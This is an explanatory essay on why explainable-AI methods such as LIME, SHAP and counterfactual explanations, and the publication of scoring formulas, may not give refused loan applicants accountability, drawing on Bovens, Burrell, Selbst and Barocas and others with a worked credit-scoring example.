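# Limits of explainable AI: why expert knowledge and technical transparency may not give accountability

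## What explanation, transparency and accountability mean

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model turns inputs into a prediction using a rule that a computer has worked out from past cases. Lenders use such models to score applicants, doctors use them to support diagnoses, and judges in some countries use them to estimate whether a defendant would be dangerous on bail. Engineers want explanations so that they can find faults, and people want to know why a decision went against them. Writers on the subject often do not distinguish between explanation, transparency and accountability. A hypothetical loan refusal helps to show the differences.

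### A refused loan

A lender scores each applicant with this formula:

score = 40 + 0.5 × income − 10 × missed payments − 0.3 × debt

Income is annual, in thousands of euros, and debt is a percentage of income. A score of 50 passes. One applicant earns 30,000 euros, has missed one payment and has debt equal to 40% of her income. Her score is 40 + 15 − 10 − 12 = 33, and the lender turns her down.

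The formula is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can read its rules or weights directly. A short decision tree is another example. The opposite is a black-box model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) describes two kinds: a function too complicated for any human to grasp, and one that a company keeps secret. Even this formula would be a black box to the applicant if the lender kept its weights secret. Transparency is the availability of information about a system and its use, such as the formula itself, which records feed it, or how often staff overrule it.

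### Ways of explaining the score

One way to explain the refusal is to disclose the formula. Many models are too large to explain this way, so developers use a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the result.

The two dominant methods are LIME and SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the case, runs each through the black box, and fits a simple model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The simple model's weights are the explanation, and they hold only for cases close to the original. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among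 players. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. These changes usually depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Each feature's share is its average change, and the shares add up to the difference between the average output and the applicant's own.

For a weighted sum like the lender's, with inputs that vary independently, Lundberg and Lee show that each input's share is its weight times the applicant's difference from the average. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 44, half a missed payment and debt of 30, which gives a score of 48. The refused applicant scores 15 points lower. Income accounts for 0.5 × (30 − 44) = −7 points, the missed payment for −5 and debt for −3. Using a baseline other than the average applicant would give different shares.

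These shares are exact for the lender's formula. For a black box, LIME's shares are approximate. Rudin argues that a second model used to explain the first must differ from it somewhere, because if the two matched everywhere, nobody would need the original. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what actually produced the output.

A refusal letter usually has no room for a full attribution, so it gives a reason code, a short standard phrase such as "income too low" or "debt too high". Either would be accurate in this case, since debt lowers the applicant's score by 12 points. But if she took the second phrase as advice and paid off all her debt, she would score 45 and be refused again.

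A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as something lenders could offer without disclosing how their models work. In their definition, some variables take new values, all others stay constant, and the score changes; ideally, the inputs change as little as possible. The refused applicant would have scored exactly 50 with an income of 64 and nothing else changed, or with an income of 44 and no missed payment. Several counterfactuals can be true at once, and Wachter and colleagues think a few varied ones will often be more useful than the single closest one.

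The assumption that "nothing else changed" can mislead. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) reports a longstanding criticism that counterfactuals treat inputs as independent when in life they change together. The loan applicant, for example, owes 12,000 euros. If her income rose and her debt stayed at that amount, her debt as a percentage of income would fall, and she would pass at an income of about 53,500 euros. The figure of 64,000 is correct for the formula, but it is poor advice for her because it assumes that percentage stays fixed.

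### What it takes to be accountable

None of these explanations obliges the lender to answer to anybody. Most writers on algorithms take their definition of accountability from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which concerns the institutions of the European Union, Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences if the judgement is unfavourable. The forum can be a court, an audit office, a parliament, a professional tribunal or, less formally, the press.

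Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of consequences, and some require only reporting and debate. Bovens insists on including it, because without it he sees only "non-committal provision of information". He avoids the word "sanctions" so that the definition can include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) and *Accountability Capture* (2025) apply his framework to algorithmic systems.

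Suppose the lender now puts its formula on its website and does nothing more.

| Part of Bovens's relationship | State of things after publication |
|---|---|
| Actor and forum | The lender is the actor. Nobody in particular is on the other side. |
| Obligation | None. The lender published by choice and can take the page down. |
| Explanation of conduct | Partly there. The applicant can work out a score, but cannot see what the lender has on file about her. |
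| Justification | Missing. The page gives no grounds for charging 10 points per missed payment or for drawing the line at 50. |
| Questions | Anyone may ask. The lender need not reply. |
| Judgement | No one has the job of ruling on the refusal. |
| Consequences | None, even if the refusal was a mistake. |

Justification is the easiest of these to overlook, because a published formula looks like a full answer even though it only shows how the 33 was calculated. To justify using the formula, the lender would need repayment records showing that people who score under 50 default too often, and would have to defend what it counts as "too often". Huang and Grote treat justification as a separate purpose of explanation, which concerns the model's use on everybody rather than a single refusal. They assign the work to experts, who validate and audit the model, and hold that the public is entitled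 to assurance that somebody competent has done so.

It can also be hard to identify the actor. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which a decision passes through so many people that outsiders cannot tell whom to call to account. At the lender, a software firm may have fitted the weights, a risk committee chosen the pass mark and a clerk typed in the missed payment. The formula does not show who did any of this. Bovens's simplest remedy is to hold the organisation as a whole to account, so that the forum does not have to work out who did what.

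The applicant's own role is less settled. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) treats regulators as the forum and adds the public as a third party that needs its own ways to seek redress. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* gives the injured person a more central role, arguing that being harmed by blameworthy action almost always makes someone a member of the forum, with standing to demand explanations. But even if the applicant is owed an explanation, the lender can ignore her demand unless a court or ombudsman backs it.

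### Who wants an explanation, and what for

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, think it is a mistake to ask whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. They distinguish the information a system provides from the understanding a person gets from it. One of their cases is a loan application. The same refusal raises quite different questions for the programmer, the applicant and the people between them.

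Developers want to find faults, so a developer at the lender might ask whether the 10-point penalty reflects a real pattern or a few odd records. This was long the main use of explainable AI. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study, found that the most common users of explanations were engineers and data scientists, who used them mostly to check models before release, and that organisations rarely showed explanations to the people a model affected. According to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), an organisation that deploys a system may want to know whether it informs staff decisions and cuts costs, while affected people may want to know whether it discriminates.

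Caseworkers, the staff who deal with applicants, need an explanation they can pass on. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers, including five in banking, where automated systems approved or denied loans and staff told applicants the result. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and one denied, and could only apologize to the second. These interviews show that staff can have to answer to applicants for a decision they didn't make and can't see the reasons for, though five bankers are too few to show how common this is.

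Regulators and auditors want formal documents that prove compliance. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that this formality may conflict with the simplicity end users want. An affected person, meaning someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the help of a model, wants to know why the answer was no and what she can do about it. She may also bring in an expert intermediary (a lawyer, auditor, statistician or adviser) to interpret the system for her. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, observe that lawyers and their clients need different information, and that lawyers may lack both the power to audit a system and the skill to read raw audit results.

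These interests also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues mention a lender's fear that applicants who understand the model too well will game it. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, concludes that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc explanation automatically meets the recipient's need. The applicant seldom pays for the explanation, and whoever does tends to decide whose need it meets.

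### Recourse and contestation

An applicant who is refused a loan can seek recourse or contest the decision. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a different decision next time. Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong to have it reversed. European Union law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestation by what each assumes about the decision. Recourse assumes that the lender was right to refuse the applicant because she would not have repaid the loan, and good advice changes both her score and her ability to repay. In contestation, the applicant argues that she would have repaid and that the decision should therefore change. Huang and Grote add that recourse is cooperative, whereas in contestation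 the lender may have good reason to hope she finds nothing wrong with the decision.

Suppose the missed payment is a clerical error. Without it she scores 43 and is still refused. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and they say contestability depends on the first. By that standard she can contest the refusal, and the review may find more errors. If the lender also counted a loan she has already repaid, and her true debt is 15% of her income, her score is 50.5 and she should have been approved. The advice to earn 64,000 euros would not have revealed these errors, because the calculation behind it assumes the lender's records are correct.

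Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence should reverse a lender's decision by the lender's own standards. The first is wrong data. The second is overlooked information about the person. For example, two of the bankers in the study by Lee and colleagues felt their system had failed to account for bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance events or natural disasters. The third is disagreement among models. If other equally well-supported models would have approved the applicant, the refusal rests on an arbitrary choice between models.

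One counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. Recourse requires features that a person can change, such as debt, while a discrimination complaint depends on features she mostly cannot change, like race, sex or age, and on statements of the form "a man with the same record would have got the loan". Huang and Grote point out that a fair check would also have to cover combinations of these features, so the number of counterfactuals grows exponentially with the number of features. A lender that is free to choose which counterfactual to send can pick one that is harmless to itself.

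### Two objections

Explainable AI is meant to give an applicant information that helps her understand a refusal and get it corrected. One objection is that even a simple, open model needs an expert to interpret it. Lundberg and Lee assume the contrary when they write that a simple model is its own best explanation and "is easy to understand". Ribeiro and colleagues are more careful, and say that interpretability depends on the audience. Huang and Grote cite an argument by Grote and a co-author, Paulo, that reading algorithmic explanations correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the domain, which nobody can presume in laypeople. They also cite research finding that children come to reason counterfactually about the past somewhere between the ages of five and twelve, which gives some support to the view that laypeople can understand explanations. The objection is false if people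 without training in statistics or machine learning can, unaided, do about as well as trained readers at using a formula or an explanation to say why the applicant failed, what would have changed the result and whether something looks wrong. If trained readers also get these things wrong, the objection understates the problem.

The other objection is that knowing how a system works does not make anyone answer for what it does. Under Bovens's definition, this is almost true by definition, since information can exist without a forum. It is more useful to test whether the objection holds in practice. Publishing information about a system might create a forum, such as when a journalist recalculates the scores or an embarrassed lender reopens its files. This objection is also false if disclosure alone regularly gets wrong decisions reversed, or brings consequences for the people who made them,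 where nobody has the power to compel an answer.

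## The arguments that transparency does not produce accountability

Even if a lender publishes its scoring formula, an applicant may be unable to understand it, judge whether it is fair, or get a bad refusal reversed. Critics of transparency make arguments about each of these problems, some much stronger than others.

### Three kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why outsiders cannot tell how an algorithm works. *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), an essay about the paper on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, calls them intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity. Intentional opacity occurs when a company hides its method so that rivals cannot copy it or applicants cannot game it. Illiterate opacity occurs because most people are not trained to read code. Intrinsic opacity comes from scale. A machine-learning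 system may derive its rules from billions of examples, each with thousands of properties, and even its engineers may be unable to follow the result.

Of these three, publishing a model removes only secrecy, because the other two don't depend on access. If a lender publishes the short formula from the loan example, anyone who can do the sum can see how the lender scores people. If it publishes several thousand lines of code, that helps programmers but hardly anyone else. If it publishes a neural network, a model made of millions of adjustable numbers, even a programmer who opens the file understands little more than the applicant does.

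This is right about what one person can learn by inspecting an algorithm, but others can inspect it for her. The essay proposes appointing auditors to examine algorithms in the public interest, much as regulators examine medicines, and repeats Burrell's suggestion of training journalists to explain technical matters to the public. According to the essay, the only remedy for opacity that comes from scale is to design the system differently.

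Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, adapt Burrell's scheme and point out that secrecy and the need for specialist training are not unique to algorithms. Bank managers could always refuse people without disclosing their reasons, and most taxpayers cannot understand the tax code.

### Who can read an interpretable model

Even when a model is small and public, someone has to be able to understand it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, a paper about credit scoring, counts a model as interpretable if someone "sufficiently well-versed in the intricacies of ML" (machine learning) could in principle understand it. Górski's example is logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs, as the lender's formula does, and then converts the total into a probability.

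That conversion makes the weights hard to read. Suppose a missed payment has a weight of −0.7, which in this kind of model roughly halves the odds of repayment. Someone with a 90% chance of repaying (odds of 9 to 1) drops 8 percentage points, to about 82%, and someone with a 50% chance drops 17 points, to about 33%. A lay reader couldn't tell from the published weight that its effect varies this way.

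The argument from expert interpretation can be set out like this:

1. A model is interpretable only to readers who have certain knowledge.
2. Most affected people do not have that knowledge.
3. People can use a model to hold a lender to account only if they understand it themselves.
4. So publishing an interpretable model does not enable most affected people to hold a lender to account.

Interpretability depends on the reader, but whether most people lack the necessary knowledge also depends on the model. Cynthia Rudin argues that developers can choose models that people need far less training to read. Anyone who can read can apply one of her examples, a list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise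 it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that, on data from a Florida county, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula that some American courts use.

"Interpretable" therefore covers models that vary widely in how hard they are to understand. Selbst and Barocas name four mathematical properties that make a model easier to grasp, meaning easier for a person to run in her head. A model is linear if equal changes in an input always have the same effect. It is monotonic if raising an input always pushes the output in the same direction. It is continuous if small changes in an input never make the output jump. It has low dimensionality if it uses few variables. The lender's formula has all four properties, although the pass mark adds a jump, since 49.9 fails and 50 passes.

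In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) prefer readable models to post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold", but warn that choosing a readable model can mean accepting less accuracy. Rudin thinks that little or no accuracy is usually lost when the data are a table of meaningful variables, as credit records mostly are.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that people must understand the model themselves. Patients usually rely on doctors to read their scans, and most defendants rely on lawyers to argue their appeals. Górski compares a bank that buys a credit score to a judge who hears an expert witness. Polish courts can reject an expert's opinion but rarely do. Even so, a court cannot simply state in its judgment that an expert has decided the case.

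Relying on experts works tolerably well in medicine because a patient can usually get a second opinion, the doctor owes her a duty of care, and a professional body can strike off a bad doctor. Someone refused a loan has little of this protection. The people who understand the model work for the lender. An outside statistician would need the model and the applicant's file, and might well charge more than the loan is worth to her. Her main problem is that she is unlikely to have an expert on her side. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) argues more generally that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. That audience also has to interpret the model correctly, and experiments show that even experts sometimes misread explanations.

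### Rules that are clear but make no sense

An applicant who understands the rule used to judge her may still have no idea whether it is a good one. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are too many and too entangled for anyone to follow, and nonintuitive when people can follow the rules but cannot see why they should hold. They discuss a finding that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. If an employer gave candidates five extra points for installing a different browser, every candidate would understand the rule, but hardly anyone could say whether it was fair.

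Their argument starts from the legal question of whether the basis for a decision is sound and permissible. A description of a model gives only the rule it follows. To judge that rule, people rely on intuition, which works best when the rule is obviously right or wrong. But much of the value of machine learning lies in finding patterns that nobody would have guessed. So even a clear description leaves the legal question unsettled in many of the cases where machine learning is most useful.

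Selbst and Barocas illustrate this with a well-known model that predicted complications from pneumonia. It had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Anyone who knew a little about the two illnesses could see that something was wrong. Asthma patients in the records really had done better, because they came to hospital earlier and got faster, more intensive treatment. Selbst and Barocas think that if the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead, even a specialist would not know how to interpret the link.

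Intuition can also mislead. In another famous case, researchers found that a model relied on snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. Selbst and Barocas write in a footnote that, until they checked, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow. They suspect the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

Some legal scholars would restrict models to variables with an evident connection to the outcome, or presume discrimination where no one can show such a connection. Selbst and Barocas object that an odd pattern may reflect a legitimate factor that nobody has measured. They would rather make developers document their choices, including the options they rejected and the goal they set. A credit score built to minimise defaults differs from one built to maximise profit, and the finished formula may not show which goal its makers chose.

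Documentation can provide information that the model cannot, but the lender writes it, and someone outside the lender has to be able to demand it and judge it. Selbst and Barocas suggest publishing it as an impact assessment or releasing it during a lawsuit. Readable rules are still worth having, as the asthma case shows. A test on the hospital's past records would not have exposed the error, because the pattern was real in those records. Finding the error required someone who could see the rule and knew some medicine.

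### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Górski draws a related distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone reached a result) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). The losing party in a court case expects the judge to set out the facts, the law and the reasoning that connects them, not a record of which neurons fired. In Górski's view, explainable AI often provides something closer to an account of how the system reached its result than to a justification for it.

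If the lender tells the refused applicant how many points each input took off her score, it gives her a technical explanation. To justify the refusal, it would have to set out the records it relied on, why they matter, and the law and contract terms that let it refuse her. Górski cites European guidelines that cover much of this. Under them, an organisation should explain which categories of data it uses, why they are relevant, how it builds the profile, and how it uses the profile in the decision.

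Górski argues that consumers have a right to an explanation so that they can protect their interests, including by contesting a lender's decision. Technical explanations grew out of developers' needs, and Górski thinks they seldom give consumers anything to act on. A lender that provides them complies only formally, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". Górski concludes that the right must include a justification, and reads the EU's Consumer Credit Directive as requiring one.

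Górski takes the distinction between justification and explanation partly from legal realism, which stressed how far a judge's stated reasons can differ from the real ones. Lenders who owed only a justification could likewise write a respectable one that had little to do with the model. If a model relies heavily on applicants' postcodes and the letter gives income as the reason, the letter might be a good justification for refusing somebody, but it would be a false account of this refusal. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, but notes that they might state falsehoods convincingly. Somebody, even if only an auditor, still needs a faithful technical explanation to check the letter against.

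The comparison with judges also supports a different position, that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* treats explanations as a way for interested parties to assess whether a decision is justified. If that is their purpose, the argument goes, machines should not have to explain themselves better than people, who cannot report the processes in their own brains and often invent reasons afterwards. Judges are no exception. A 2018 review by McEwen and colleagues found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors alike, and appeal courts give trial judges wide latitude on matters such as whether a witness was believable. We still accept stated reasons from people, so we should accept similar ones from machines, such as which factors counted and how heavily.

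This is a good reply to the demand that every applicant see a model's inner workings, but a much weaker reply to the claim that transparency falls short of accountability. Nobody needs to see inside the heads of judges and loan officers to hold them accountable, because they answer to appeal courts and managers who can reverse their decisions. A model cannot answer to anyone, so a person or company has to be accountable for its decisions.

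Stating a reason also does not make it worth much. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person added "because I have to make copies", which does not explain why they should go first. This was a small favour, so the result may not carry over to something as serious as a loan refusal, but it is a reason to be cautious about explanations from both people and machines.

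### Knowledge without power

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) questions the whole chain of reasoning behind calls for transparency: people who can observe a system gain insight into it, and that insight lets them govern it and hold it to account. The paper lists ten limitations of this ideal, of which the most relevant here concerns power. Exposure changes an organisation's behaviour only if someone can act on what is revealed, or if the organisation fears embarrassment. The paper's example of organisations with little to fear is data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, which have so far withstood calls for openness. If misconduct continues after it becomes widely known, openness may just make people more cynical.

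Two other limitations they describe apply directly to lenders. An organisation can obey a disclosure rule by releasing so much material that nobody finds the important part. Disclosure also shows a system at only one moment, and the system keeps changing, so the formula an applicant downloads in June may not be the one the lender used to reject her in March.

Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system rather than inside it, because an algorithm works together with the people and institutions around it. At the lender, these would include the firm that supplies credit records and the staff who can override a score.

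Their argument shows that visibility alone is not enough for accountability, but they accept that looking inside a system can bring insight and prompt further investigation. Power without information is not enough either. An appeals officer who can reverse any refusal but cannot see the file can only guess which refusals to reverse.

### The burden on the individual

The law often leaves it to the person who receives an explanation to act on it. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, examine whether the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to an explanation. They fear that the search for such a right is at best a distraction and at worst the source of a new "transparency fallacy", which a follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), describes as "an illusion of remedy". They think meaningful information about an algorithm's logic is easier to produce than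 people commonly suppose, but they worry that individual rights in privacy law have, as the abstract puts it, "unreasonably burdened the average data subject", the person whose data an organisation holds.

Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 500 people a year, and one in 20 of them, or 25 people, asks for an explanation. If one in five of those 25 spots the mistake and gets it reversed, the lender corrects five refusals and leaves 495 in place, even though it has respected everyone's rights. If all the errors came from one faulty data feed, an inspector who found the fault could correct all 500.

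Selbst and Barocas criticize privacy notices for treating privacy as something each person can protect by making better-informed choices. They similarly argue that counterfactual explanations shift responsibility for bad outcomes from a system's designers to the people it affects.

Edwards and Veale put more hope in other parts of the GDPR, including impact assessments, certification, and a duty to build privacy protections into systems from the start, which put the work on organisations. But they also list the rights to erase one's data and to move it to another company, which, like a right to an explanation, depend on individuals asking.

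The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh offers the main defence of an individual right to explanation in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She bases it on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People who live under powerful institutions that they cannot easily avoid need to be able to represent their own interests to them, so they need to know what rules an institution applies and how those rules are supposed to be justified. This differs considerably from a right to a list of SHAP values, and is close to what Górski wants. Her argument also holds despite the arithmetic above. A right that corrects only five refusals may still matter a great deal to those five people, and one successful challenge can reveal a fault that affects everyone, which helps the others if whoever hears the challenge can order the lender to reopen their files. Vredenburgh's argument is a good reason to have the right,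 but not to rely on it alone.

### How explanations can shift blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) go further than the other critics in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*. They think post-hoc explanations could reduce accountability by directing blame away from a system's developers.

Some of the blame may go to the system. People judge blame partly by the reasons someone acted on. A post-hoc explanation looks like a statement of reasons, so it can make a program seem to have acted deliberately and to deserve blame. But a program cannot suffer punishment, and blaming it compensates nobody. Blame may also go to the people affected, whom Lima and colleagues call "patients". An applicant who learns that she would have passed with an income of 64,000 euros appears to have controlled the outcome, although she had no control over the formula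 and probably little over her salary. People may also blame the system's users, such as the lender's staff, because they are closest to the decision. Developers choose what the explanations contain, so they can encourage people to blame the system, its users or the people affected.

The evidence for the first part is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed AI systems for harm, including one where they blamed a system that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed a human judge. Those findings concern AI systems in general. Lima and colleagues base the further claim, that an explanation increases the blame, on theories about how blame works, and they word it cautiously.

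A court can also hold a company liable no matter whom the public blames. Lima and colleagues warn that rules that clash with popular ideas of responsibility may provoke a backlash or slow the adoption of useful systems. That is possible, but courts already hold employers liable for the mistakes of staff whom the public might blame personally.

They recommend interpretable models over post-hoc explanations, because building an interpretable model requires developers to think about how the system reaches its decisions. They also want developers to test explanations on the people who will receive them. But interpretable models may not protect applicants from blame, because a lender with a simple public formula can tell the people it refuses that they knew the rules.

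### Secrecy as a choice

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) ask why so many systems stay closed, whereas most of these critics ask what is still missing once a system is open. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but has its own interests, and the principal cannot easily check what the agent is doing. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and those who build and use decision systems as its agents. The systems they have in mind include language models and autonomous AI agents as well as scoring models.

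Organisations usually defend secrecy by saying that applicants would game a public system or that rivals would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that this is sometimes true. But a decision-maker with something to hide would give the same reasons, and secrecy makes it hard to tell when those reasons are legitimate. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that decision-makers should not have the final word on what to disclose.

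They propose starting with a system's error profile, the pattern of its mistakes across types of decision and groups of people. Imagine that among 1,000 applicants, a lender wrongly refuses 120 who would have repaid and wrongly approves 15 who default. The lender loses much of the loan when a borrower defaults, but only some interest when it wrongly refuses an applicant, who may lose a home. So the lender has a motive to set its pass mark higher than the public would want, and a lopsided error profile is a clue that it has done so. Publishing these figures would not help anyone game the formula or copy it. If the figures looked bad, the lender would have to disclose more unless it could rebut a legal presumption in favour of disclosure. An auditor might see details that competitors would not.

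This account is the most favorable to transparency of those discussed here. Disclosure is how the principal supervises the agent, and without it the public would struggle to know if anything was wrong. The proposal also provides much of what is missing when a lender only publishes its formula on a website, because the lender would have to justify itself to a court or regulator that could order it to reveal more.

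The idea is easier to accept for a welfare office than for a private lender, which will say that it is the agent of its shareholders. Cofone and Strandburg extend it only to some private decision-makers. It is also hard to apply in practice, because a lender rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The figure of 120 would therefore have to be an estimate, probably made by the lender.

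## What an explanation can prove about a decision

An applicant who has the lender's whole formula can calculate her score of 33 and see that it falls 17 points short. But the formula doesn't determine which of her three figures was the main reason, and two lenders that used it honestly could give her different answers.

### The main reason depends on the comparison

Each factor's share of her shortfall depends on the baseline, the reference case she is compared with. In the earlier example, she (income 30, one missed payment, debt 40) was compared with an average applicant who earned 44,000 euros. Those shares would change if better-paid people applied the following year and the average income rose to 50,000, or if the lender compared her only with people who just passed, who earn less than average but have cleaner records.

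| Baseline | Baseline's score | Income | Missed payments | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (income 44, 0.5 missed payments, debt 30) | 48 | −7 | −5 | −3 |
| Average applicant a year later (income 50, 0.5 missed payments, debt 30) | 51 | −10 | −5 | −3 |
| Average of those who just passed (income 36, none missed, debt 20) | 52 | −3 | −10 | −6 |

All of these rows are correct. Income is the main reason when the applicant is compared with either average applicant. When the comparison is with people who just passed, the missed payment is the main reason and income ranks last.

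Regulation B requires American lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. In its official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB (the federal consumer-finance regulator) lets lenders pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Lenders may also use any other method that gives results substantially similar to either of these.

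According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so this lender could list all three factors. The choice of reasons matters more when a model has dozens of inputs or the letter gives only one reason. Suppose again that the missed payment is a clerical error. A letter citing missed payments would lead the applicant to the mistake, but one citing only her income would give her no reason to check her payment record.

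Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* for comparing her with people who only just passed, because a refusal notice should explain why the lender refused someone instead of approving her and show her where she fell short. The table supports them, since the first average applicant scores 48 and would have failed too. Comparing her with him cannot explain why she failed and others passed. They also examine a procedure from researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo. It permits a reference close to the pass mark, but its published example uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every input. The argument for comparing her with people who only just passed narrows the choice of reference, but a lender could still define "just passed" as 50 to 52 or as 50 to 60.

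The applicant can get definite answers to narrower questions. If her missed payments alone had matched those of the people who just passed, she would have scored 43. If her debt had matched theirs too, she would have scored 49. On this comparison, she needed all three improvements to pass, so calling one factor the "main" one only describes how the points are divided among the three.

### When the methods disagree

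Explanation methods can also give different results when inputs to a black box act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on SHAP's averaging rule splits the 4 points equally, 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would have removed all 4 points, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the credit-use figure was wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

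Ranking factors by how much changing each one alone would alter a decision can miss the factors that caused it. When two problems are present and either is enough to trigger the same penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so the ranking would give both a share of zero.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had run into conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement while training a model. This could mean fewer surprises for developers, but two methods can agree and still leave out what an applicant needs to know.

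Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, show how much explanation methods can disagree. They trained one black-box model on income data with 12 inputs and used four methods to explain its prediction for the same person. One version of SHAP gave the first input a large share, while DiCE, which uses counterfactuals, gave the ninth input the largest. Bordt and colleagues think no expert could determine which was right by examining the model further, because a complicated function has no single true reason for its output. LIME and SHAP both measure something sensible, but LIME measures how the output changes close to the person, while SHAP compares her with a reference population.

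This does little harm when everyone wants the same result, as when a company builds skin-cancer software with the doctors who will use it. Bordt and colleagues call such settings cooperative. A loan refusal is adversarial, because the applicant may use the explanation against the lender that wrote it. Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that let the lender influence the explanation without falsifying anything: the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model's boundary between approval and refusal, and the reference data. The applicant also cannot decide whether to trust the lender in the usual way, by seeing whether its explanations hold up over many exchanges, because she may deal with it only once.

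Bordt and colleagues show that lenders can tailor explanations to suit themselves, but not how many do. A lender that committed in advance to one method and one baseline could no longer tailor its explanations to awkward applicants, although it could still choose a method that suited it in general.

A lender could also leave the bias in its model and present an explanation that makes the model look fair. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes this practice as "fairwashing", a term that Aïvodji and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is possible because a post-hoc method produces only an account of the model, which a designer can make look better than the model's behaviour. An auditor with access to the model could in principle expose the mismatch. Choosing selectively among defensible explanations is harder to catch, because every statement in the letter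 could be true.

Galinkin concludes that relying on current methods may be worse than not using them. That seems too strong for developers looking for faults in their own models, who have no motive to fool themselves. The conclusion is easier to accept for a refused applicant who can see only the letter.

### Two tests of the same explanation

Shanklin and colleagues prove that accepted tests of an explanation's faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, which limits the tests' value as a safeguard.

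Suppose a lender's risk score adds 60 points for a bankruptcy, a court judgment or both, and 20 points for a missed payment. An applicant with all three scores 80 points and is refused. One explanation of the refusal cites the bankruptcy, and another cites the missed payment.

| Test | "Bankruptcy" | "Missed payment" | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness: remove what the explanation names and see how far the score falls | Falls by 0 | Falls by 20 | "Missed payment" |
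| Sufficiency: keep only what the explanation names and see how much of the score is left | 60 left | 20 left | "Bankruptcy" |

Both tests are sound. The reason code "bankruptcy" could mean that the score depended on the bankruptcy, which is false because the court judgment would have added the same 60 points without it. It could also mean that the bankruptcy was enough to produce most of the score, which is true. The code alone doesn't show which of these the lender is claiming.

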